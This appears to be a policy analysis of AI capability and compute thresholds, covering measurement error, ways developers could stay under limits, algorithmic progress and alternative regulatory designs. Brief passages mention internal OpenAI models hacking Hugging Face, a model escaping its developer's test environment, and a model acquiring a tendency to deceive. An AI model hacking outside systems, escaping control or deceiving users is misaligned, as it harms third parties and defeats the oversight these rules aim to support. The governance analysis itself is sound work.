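Suppose a law sets a limit of 150 on a capabilities index, and a model scores 148 with a 90% interval of 3 points either way. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on each side of the score, so the standard deviation is 3 / 1.645 = 1.82 points. The limit is 2 / 1.82 = 1.10 standard deviations above the score, which leaves about a 14% chance that the model's true score is above the limit.

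A model that scored 152 would have the same 14% chance of being under the limit, and its developer would raise this in court. If the regulator wanted no more than a 5% chance of approving a model that was over the limit, it would have to refuse any model that scored above 147. For a 1% chance, the cutoff would be about 145.8, which is 4.2 points below the limit. At the recent pace of progress, 4.2 points equals three and a half months of development.

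The calculation also assumes that the tests are right on average. If incomplete elicitation typically lowers scores by 2 points, the best estimate for this model is 150, and the chance that the model is over the limit rises from 14% to 50%. The published interval doesn't account for this error, because it reflects only the results that testers obtained.

Weighing a drone leaves almost no doubt about the result. Suppose a scale reads 249 g for a drone, with a 90% interval of 0.2 g either way. The 250 g limit is more than eight standard deviations away, so the chance that the drone is over it is effectively zero. The owners of DJI's Mini 5 Pro and the regulators disagreed about how much tolerance to allow, but they could agree on what the drone weighed. Anyone who doubted the figure could weigh the drone on another scale, and its weight would be the same whether or not it was being tested.

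## How would a capability threshold for AI be evaded, and how fast would it lose effect?

A company could stay under a capability threshold by selling models that score just below it and keeping stronger ones for its own use. Customers could make up much of the difference by using more computing power. They could also wait about half a year for an equally capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The compute needed to reach a given capability probably falls at least threefold each year, and perhaps tenfold. A fixed capability threshold would still cover the strongest models, but within a year or so it would also cover cheap and widely available ones.

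### Models just below the limit

No law limits a model's score on a capabilities index, so companies have had no reason to keep scores below a limit. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, at least five models from four companies scored between 148.7 and 149.9 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a limit of 150 would have exempted them all. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a company that lowered a model's score by one point to stay under the limit would give up less than four weeks of progress.

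Developers also have some control over a model's final score, because later training can raise it by about 10 points, as Kaplan's figures for the Claude Sonnet models showed. A developer facing a limit of 140 could test its model during training, stop at 139, and resume if the limit rose. It could also lower the overall score by leaving the model weak at tasks its customers rarely need, while keeping it strong at programming.

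A developer could also release only the smaller models in a family. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4, which scored 156, and two smaller versions, mini and nano, which scored 149 and 146. Under a limit of 150, OpenAI could have sold the two smaller models and withheld the large one. GPT-5.4 mini scored only about a point below GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model seven months earlier.

A large model that never goes on sale can be used to improve smaller ones through distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review by Anson Ho, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the compute. A law that judged each model separately would exempt a small model like this even if it was distilled from one far above the limit.

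### Models that companies keep for themselves

Some of the strongest models never reach customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Mowshowitz reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. By November, Anthropic had an internal model about 7 index points above its best released one, a lead equal to roughly half a year of progress.

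A threshold that takes effect only at release would not cover models that a developer uses only internally. These models can still affect outsiders. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally hacked Hugging Face. Internal models also give their developer an advantage over competitors, because they write code and produce training data for the next generation of models.

Anthropic's innocent explanation is that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. A company might also hold a model back because it considers it too dangerous to sell. An outside regulator could not easily tell such caution from evasion. Anthropic itself was less sure than before of its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

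### More computing power, tools and teams

A model's measured ability depends on how much computing power it may use on a task. Models work through a problem by producing tokens, and testers limit how many. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when Lyptus Research raised the limit for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon on hacking tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

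That is a 3.4-fold gain from a fivefold increase in tokens. Lyptus found that time horizons on these tasks had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, so the extra tokens were equivalent to about ten months of progress. If the law set a limit of eight hours, the same model would exceed it only when tested with the larger token budget.

Extra tokens are also cheap. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, computing power cannot always make up for a weaker model. In AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the same token limit as Opus 4.6 and kept pace with it up to step 11 of 32, but then stalled.

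Further training can add even more capability. Epoch AI lists an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from about ten times more training compute. The developer of a closed model decides who may train it further, but anyone with enough chips can further train an open-weight model and remove its safeguards.

Tools and teams of agents raise a similar problem, because the law would have to specify whether the threshold applied to the model alone or to everything a customer built around it. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that many multi-agent systems rely on elaborate prompts, which customers can write themselves. How much a team adds depends on how well the work divides, and Epoch AI argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work could hold back even millions of automated researchers. There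 seem to be far fewer public measurements of what a team adds than of what extra tokens add, so a regulator would have little basis for setting a standard allowance.

### Open-weight and foreign models

Customers who cannot buy a closed model, one available only through its developer's service, can wait for an open-weight model to catch up. Recent estimates of the wait range from about three to ten months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, matched on hacking tests the closed models of four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, found GLM-5.2 similar to a six-month-old closed model overall and to a four-month-old one on hacking.

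The gap may have stopped narrowing. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the successor model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. AISI also warned that its result can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April.

Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, because developers can train for the tests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on private ones. The lag on private tests is probably a better guide to how open models would perform on new problems.

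A short lag can also coincide with a large difference in ability. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model only 3.4 months older, but on the same index GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the best closed model scored 60. Epoch AI's estimate from May similarly put the average lag at four months but the gap at 8 points, which would take about seven months to close at the recent pace. Open models therefore reach a fixed threshold fairly quickly even while the strongest closed models stay well ahead.

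An American threshold would not bind Z.ai, and nobody can recall a model's parameters once people have downloaded them. The White House's voluntary reviews of closed models for cyber risk reportedly do not yet cover open ones (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*). Controlling use after release would be harder still, because a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

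### How fast the necessary compute falls

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Despite the name, better training data also contribute, and Ho thinks they may account for most of the gain.

If the compute needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, then after *t* years it has fallen by *g^t*. It has fallen tenfold when *g^t* = 10, so

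t = 1 / log₁₀(g) years

At a factor of 3, this takes 1 / 0.477 = 2.1 years. At a factor of 10 it takes one year, and at 60 about seven months. Barnett cites estimates across this range.

Ho's review collects the main estimates, including two from papers Ho co-wrote and one by Aaron Scher. Ho's own best guess is 10. The lowest figure in the table comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which tested how much individual innovations contributed.

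| Estimate | Annual factor | Stated range | Years for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.2 | None | 2.9 |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 | 1.3 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 | 2 to 50 | 1.0 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 | 0.8 |

Official and academic summaries tend to use the lower figures. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6, citing a 2024 study. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites a nine-month doubling, which corresponds to a factor of 2.5 a year.

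### Why the estimates differ

The estimates cover different kinds of training. The 2024 figure of 3 covers only pretraining and uses models up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models. Scher's figure and the 2025 one include some training after pretraining, though companies publish too little about it for a reliable estimate.

There are also few data points for estimating how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. One common method is to pick a capability level, find the models that reached it with progressively less compute, and fit a line through them. With only a few models, one inefficient developer can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. But the gap mostly reflects the unusual amount of compute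 Grok 4 used for its ability.

Distillation makes progress look faster, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute its larger teacher model needed. A company that leads the field has no stronger model to distill, so its efficiency may improve more slowly than that of the companies behind it.

Some methods also help much more in large training runs than in small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older design it replaced. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. If that trend holds, most of the progress measured between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations whose value grew as companies trained larger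 models. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so this conclusion depends on extrapolating to runs 100,000 times as large.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses made-up numbers to show how the efficiency gain a company measures depends on the amount of training compute. In his example, a model trained in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP performs as well as one trained with 2025 methods and 10^26 FLOP, a gain of about 3.3 times. If the company used the new methods with only 10^25 FLOP, the gain might be 2.5 times. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold annual gains inside AI companies come from the first kind of calculation.

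A regulator who wants to know when other companies will match today's leading model should count every means they could use, including distillation and later training. The estimates of 10 to 20 are therefore probably the most useful for this purpose, though they are uncertain. The lower figures suit a secret project with few chips and no access to strong models. Such a project would also benefit less from methods that work best at large scale.

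### Two kinds of erosion

Algorithmic progress weakens compute thresholds and capability thresholds in opposite ways. It lets increasingly capable models stay below a fixed compute threshold. GPT-4, which used about twice the compute of the EU's threshold, scores 126 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148, though it used an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, little more than half the threshold.

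Lowering the threshold helps for a while. But Barnett notes that if a single consumer chip could ever train a dangerous model, controlling AI through compute would probably become impossible.

A fixed capability threshold still covers capable models as time passes, but it also covers more and more developers. GPT-5, released in August 2025, set the 150-point mark on Epoch AI's index. By May 2026, at least six companies had models that scored 150 or more, including Moonshot, which released Kimi K2.6 with open weights. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper model line, scored 156.

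The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls even faster than the compute, because chips improve too. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that a dollar buys 49% more chip performance each year. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. With both trends, the same capability would cost this much two years later:

| Annual fall in compute needed | Cost after two years |
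|---|---|
| 3-fold | $7 million |
| 10-fold | $630,000 |
| 60-fold | $18,000 |

These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments. The last figure is hard to believe, which is a good reason not to project the fastest estimates very far. But even at a factor of 3, a capability that only a few companies could afford at first would be affordable for a well-funded startup two years later.

If the threshold triggers duties, the regulator would by then be collecting paperwork on many ordinary models. If it is a ceiling, officials would have to stop thousands of people from building or running something cheap. Raising the threshold would reduce this work, but would make sense only if the capability had turned out to be harmless or society had learned to cope with it. If a model at that level can help someone make a pathogen, it remains just as dangerous when it becomes cheap.

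### What a delay of months is worth

A threshold that holds for only six months can still be useful if people use the time to prepare. AISI treats the lag of open models behind closed ones as a chance for defenders to use the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar case for slowing development, saying he wanted "enough time for society to harden around some of these new capability levels" (quoted in Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

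The value of the delay depends on how much of that work gets done. Software companies would have to fix the flaws the models find, and their customers would have to install the fixes. Hospitals and small public bodies often can't do this themselves, so someone would have to pay for it. The Next Web quotes a critic of open releases who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Six months may be enough to patch a widely used program, but probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

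Defenders also need access to the models in the meantime. If a delay keeps a new model from everyone, defenders will be no better prepared when an open-weight equivalent appears. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July hack.

AI companies can use a delay for their own safety work. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its next large training run by at least six weeks to improve its models' alignment and its security against theft. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects. However, six weeks is short, and the company set the terms itself.

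It is hard to tell whether defenders have used the time well so far. Polls that Epoch AI ran with Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. Better defences could explain this, but attackers may also have been slow to adopt the new models. Polls of individuals also provide little evidence about attacks on companies.

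A threshold would also slow the companies that obey it while leaving Chinese developers free to continue. Chinese developers might slow down somewhat too if they depend on learning from American models, but nobody has measured how much. If they did not slow down, the threshold would mainly shrink the complying companies' lead over them, which gives defenders time to prepare.

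## How could an AI threshold be designed to last?

An AI threshold is more likely to last if it triggers duties instead of bans, if someone has both the power and a deadline to revise it, and if a model cannot escape it by scoring low on a single measure. The main designs often give different results for the same model. Suppose an American company trains a model with 4 × 10^25 FLOP that scores 165 on a capabilities index and is very good at hacking. Two months earlier, a Chinese company released an open-weight model with the same score and hacking skills. The American company spends $3 billion a year on AI research, but the training run costs about $57 million at $2 per chip-hour.

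### A cheap filter, then tests

Under the most common proposal, compute determines which models need testing, and the test results determine what the developer must do. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposed an early version in which companies would report how much compute they planned to use, and only projects above 10^26 FLOP would need certification. The EU's drone rules are a precedent for using a cheap check before an expensive one. A drone under 900 g qualifies for its class by weight alone, while the maker of a heavier one can pay for an impact test.

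A filter at 10^25 FLOP would require the developer to test the example model, and its hacking skills would then lead to extra safeguards, whereas under California's 10^26 filter nobody would have to test it. Compute was a better filter when companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining. As *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains, regulators could then track chips and energy and roughly predict what a training run would produce. Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 shows that this has become much harder.

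Counting compute more strictly would cover some of the models that thresholds miss. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends including repeated computations, abandoned branches of a training run and the teacher models used for distillation. If the example model had learned from a teacher trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the total would be 1.2 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

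But *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan 2025) points out that lawmakers would have to settle many such questions. For instance, if a covered model discovers a more efficient design, is a small model built on that design also covered? States could answer differently, so the same model might exceed the threshold in one state but not in another.

The tests are a bigger weakness than the filter. OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026, and *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) objects that the framework relies on evaluation methods, metrics and assessors that do not yet exist. Until they do, a regulator could require safeguards whenever tests fail to rule out a danger, which is the approach Anthropic took with Claude Opus 4.

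A compute filter solves one problem with capability thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if the law covers developers only after a dangerous test result, they have a reason not to look for one. With a compute filter, a developer has to run the tests whatever it expects to find.

### A threshold that moves with the market

NOAA's 2020 rule allows special restrictions on a satellite system only if nobody else offers equivalent data. A similar rule for AI would impose special duties on a model only if it could do something that no other available model could. Officials would not have to keep updating a numerical threshold, and companies would gladly supply evidence of what their rivals offered.

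The example model would be exempt because anyone can download a Chinese model that hacks just as well. Equivalent closed models from OpenAI or Google would not justify an exemption if the regulator used the export-control definition of foreign availability, since American law can reach those companies. If the developer had finished its model three months earlier, before the Chinese release, the special duties would have applied.

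Such a threshold applies only to the market leader, and it lifts as soon as a supplier outside the regulator's reach catches up, even if the ability is still as dangerous. Supporters can reply that restricting one seller of a widely available product protects nobody. That is a good answer when the concern is misuse by customers, because a hacker who cannot use the American model will use the Chinese one.

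Comparing a model with others on the market is a poor way to address the risk of accidents. A similar model in China does not make the American one any less likely to escape from its developer's test environment. The comparison could therefore help decide who may buy a model, but the developer should have to test it, secure it and report incidents regardless. Officials would also struggle to tell which of two leading models was ahead, since index scores have errors of about 3 points either way.

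### Who changes the number, and when

If the compute needed for a given capability falls three- to tenfold each year, after three years a model trained with just under a fixed compute threshold will be as capable as one that would have needed 27 to 1,000 times as much compute at the start. AI thresholds therefore need a review at least once a year.

The earlier limits show the risk of leaving revision to a legislature or to a group that decides by consensus. President Clinton could not end the computer controls because a 1997 law required them, and any one partner can block a change to the 500 kg limit on military drones. California also left revision to its legislature, and Reason Foundation doubts that legislators will act on the annual advice they are due to receive.

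An agency could act faster than a legislature, but it might extend its powers far beyond what legislators intended, or lack the knowledge to choose a good threshold. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), comments from a legal research institute, takes both concerns seriously but argues that a law can limit them with regular reviews, set procedures and fixed timelines.

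A federal agency would also need clear authority to change the threshold. American courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws, and they expect Congress to speak plainly on major questions. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses how these doctrines affect the choice of definition. A revised threshold would be more likely to survive a court challenge if the statute expressly let the agency change it and listed the grounds for doing so. A ballot measure proposed in California would delegate even more, letting a new commission of seven appointed members define the capability threshold itself, according to the Legislative Analyst’s Office.

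Automatic expiry goes further than a scheduled review. Most of the temporary conditions on American satellites ended in 2023 because officials had to justify keeping them. Expiry prevents a useless restriction from staying in force because nobody reviews it, but it can also end a useful one because officials are busy or have lost interest. It suits bans, which cost companies sales. For a reporting duty, keeping the old threshold in force until someone replaces it is safer.

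### Thresholds on the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The Michigan bill sets a lower threshold of $100 million in a year, including at least $5 million on one model.

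The example model's developer spends $3 billion, so this law would cover the company whatever the model's compute or score. The company might have to report regularly on new capabilities in all its models, including those it never sells. Officials would not have to decide when a modified model counts as a new one. They could also require protection against sabotage by employees and theft of research secrets, two risks that rules about individual models tend to miss.

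Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this approach with bank regulation, where a failure in a firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. The half-metre limit on satellite images also supports the approach, since officials had only a few companies to watch. Encryption shows how it could fail, because once programmers around the world published their own code, there was no single manufacturer to regulate.

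A company could try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its spending among subsidiaries. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected firms as one, and such a split would be easy to spot with only five to ten American companies at the frontier.

Small developers are a harder problem. The state-commissioned *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) warns that developer thresholds may miss firms like DeepSeek and catch large companies whose main business is not AI. A startup that spent $200 million a year could afford to train the example model, but the $1 billion threshold would exempt it.

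| Rule | Developer spends $3 billion a year | Developer spends $200 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tests above 10^25 FLOP | Must test | Must test |
| Tests above 10^26 FLOP | Exempt | Exempt |
| Special duties only if no equivalent is available | Exempt | Exempt |
| Duties above $1 billion in research spending | Covered | Exempt |

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still create risks of their own, which justify separate rules. They admit they do not have a very good answer for dangerous models from smaller companies.

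### Duties instead of bans

Governments have to choose thresholds before they know much about the danger. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Singer and colleagues, calls this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early may entrench ineffective policies and waiting may leave society exposed. The report supports California's approach, in which companies disclose evidence about risks and the state checks it.

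Triggers fit this approach because they produce information even if the number is badly chosen. The 250 g drone threshold came from weak casualty estimates, but if it was a mistake, it did far less damage than a ban at 250 g would have, because owners had to do little more than register.

A trigger alone cannot stop a company that files its reports and continues its work. Recent proposals therefore add separate emergency powers, such as the shutdown orders in California's recommendations or the power to block models in Anthropic's draft bill.

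Officials may block models even without written criteria. The American advocacy group ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". Companies cannot plan for such a limit, and outsiders cannot judge whether it works.

### Several measures at once

A rule with two tests can cover models that meet either test or only those that meet both. The 2022 chip rule required a licence only if a chip crossed both thresholds, so Nvidia avoided the requirement by slowing the interconnect. SB 53 has the same weakness. According to the Carnegie Endowment, most of its duties apply only if the developer's revenue and the model's training compute both exceed their thresholds.

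Covering models that meet either test closes this gap but also covers more harmless models. Regulators can limit the burden by imposing only light duties, such as registration, on models that meet just one test. The proposed *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, the ballot measure with the seven-member commission, lists six measures of a company's size, including valuation, research spending and staff. But it covers a company only if its models also exceed a capability threshold, so a large company could avoid coverage by keeping its models' measured capability low.

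### A cap on research compute

Some proposals from 2026 would limit the resources for AI research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to improving capabilities. In their example of a company without a cap, 64% of compute goes to this research and 19% to serving customers. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI improving AI) by a year.

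The cap limits the share of a company's chips used for research, so the permitted number grows as the company adds chips. For a company with a million chips, cutting the share from 64% to 15% would reduce research from 640,000 chips to 150,000. If the company doubled its stock of chips every year, research could return to 640,000 chips under the same cap in just over two years. Larsen and Dean consider the extra year not enough on its own and would use it to prepare a more durable policy.

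To show compliance, a company would log every computing job, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on research inputs needs such audits, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors.

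The computer controls of the 1990s show how hard it is to design a lasting threshold, because inspectors could confirm that a machine was where it should be but not what it was calculating. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks limits on inputs would be fairly easy to game and wants to combine them with safety standards and a limit on the speed of progress.

On the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic method and that "capabilities" research is hard to define. They believe extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If 6% of a company's compute went uncounted, the company could report 15% while using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows.

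AI Futures Project's earlier plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, mostly avoids the problem of definition. It suggests that companies use at least 70% of their compute for customers and 25% for safety research, and publish the results of the safety research and most of its code. A company that used the safety share to improve capabilities would then be paying for research its competitors could copy.

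Another drawback of a fixed share, acknowledged in the same plan, is that it gains most of its time while models are still relatively weak, although a delay would be more valuable later. Companies could instead be allowed to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap to be about as good as this rule, or slightly better, and would ideally use both. They belong to the group that proposed the cap, so the comparison is not independent.

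The economic model in Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gives reason to doubt that capabilities research has to shrink at all. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also takes compute from capabilities research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. These figures depend heavily on assumptions about how much safety research achieves, which nobody can yet measure.

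A cap could also let China catch up. Parrack (2026) replies in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute. At that ratio, 15% of American compute would be 1.35 times China's total. But several competing companies each hold only part of the American compute, while China might pool its chips. The advantage also depends on export controls continuing to work.

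IFP, an American think tank, would make any slowdown conditional. Officials would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed that level, the government would encourage it to move resources towards serving customers or safety work. Sceptics could accept such a rule more easily because it would impose no burden unless a company reached that level.

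### Where the comparison with earlier limits fails

Most of the earlier limits protected a military lead, and officials enforced them at the point of sale or export. An AI model can do harm before anyone sells it, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026, so officials need access to the developer during training and internal use.

The value of delay also depends on the risk. An export control that keeps a fast computer from a rival army for three years is useful even if nobody uses the time well. Delaying a model that might escape its developer's control helps only if someone makes it safer in the meantime. Staying ahead of foreign rivals can even raise the risk of accidents if a company cuts back on testing to keep its lead.

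An AI developer has more reason to cooperate over accidents than a chip smuggler has over exports, because no company wants its model to hack a business partner. AI resembles civil drones in this respect, but an AI threshold is harder to check than a drone's weight because only the developer can see its internal models unless the law gives inspectors access.

### Rules on use, and liability

Some critics would drop thresholds and regulate how people use AI instead. Developers could then experiment freely, and officials could concentrate on settings such as hiring or lending, where they already know what can go wrong.

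Rules on use can burden far more people than a threshold does. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Users are also unlikely to detect a tendency to deceive that a model acquired in training, and these rules do nothing about a model that escapes before it has any users.

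Liability would let the developer choose its precautions and make it pay if they were inadequate. SB 1047 would have combined the two approaches, requiring developers of models above its threshold to take reasonable care and letting California's attorney general sue for damages. Liability has no number that can go out of date. But it compensates people only after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a disaster that kills thousands. Victims may also struggle to prove which model helped an attacker.

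*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that, even without a statutory threshold, a court could treat a very large training run as a sign that the developer should have foreseen the harm.
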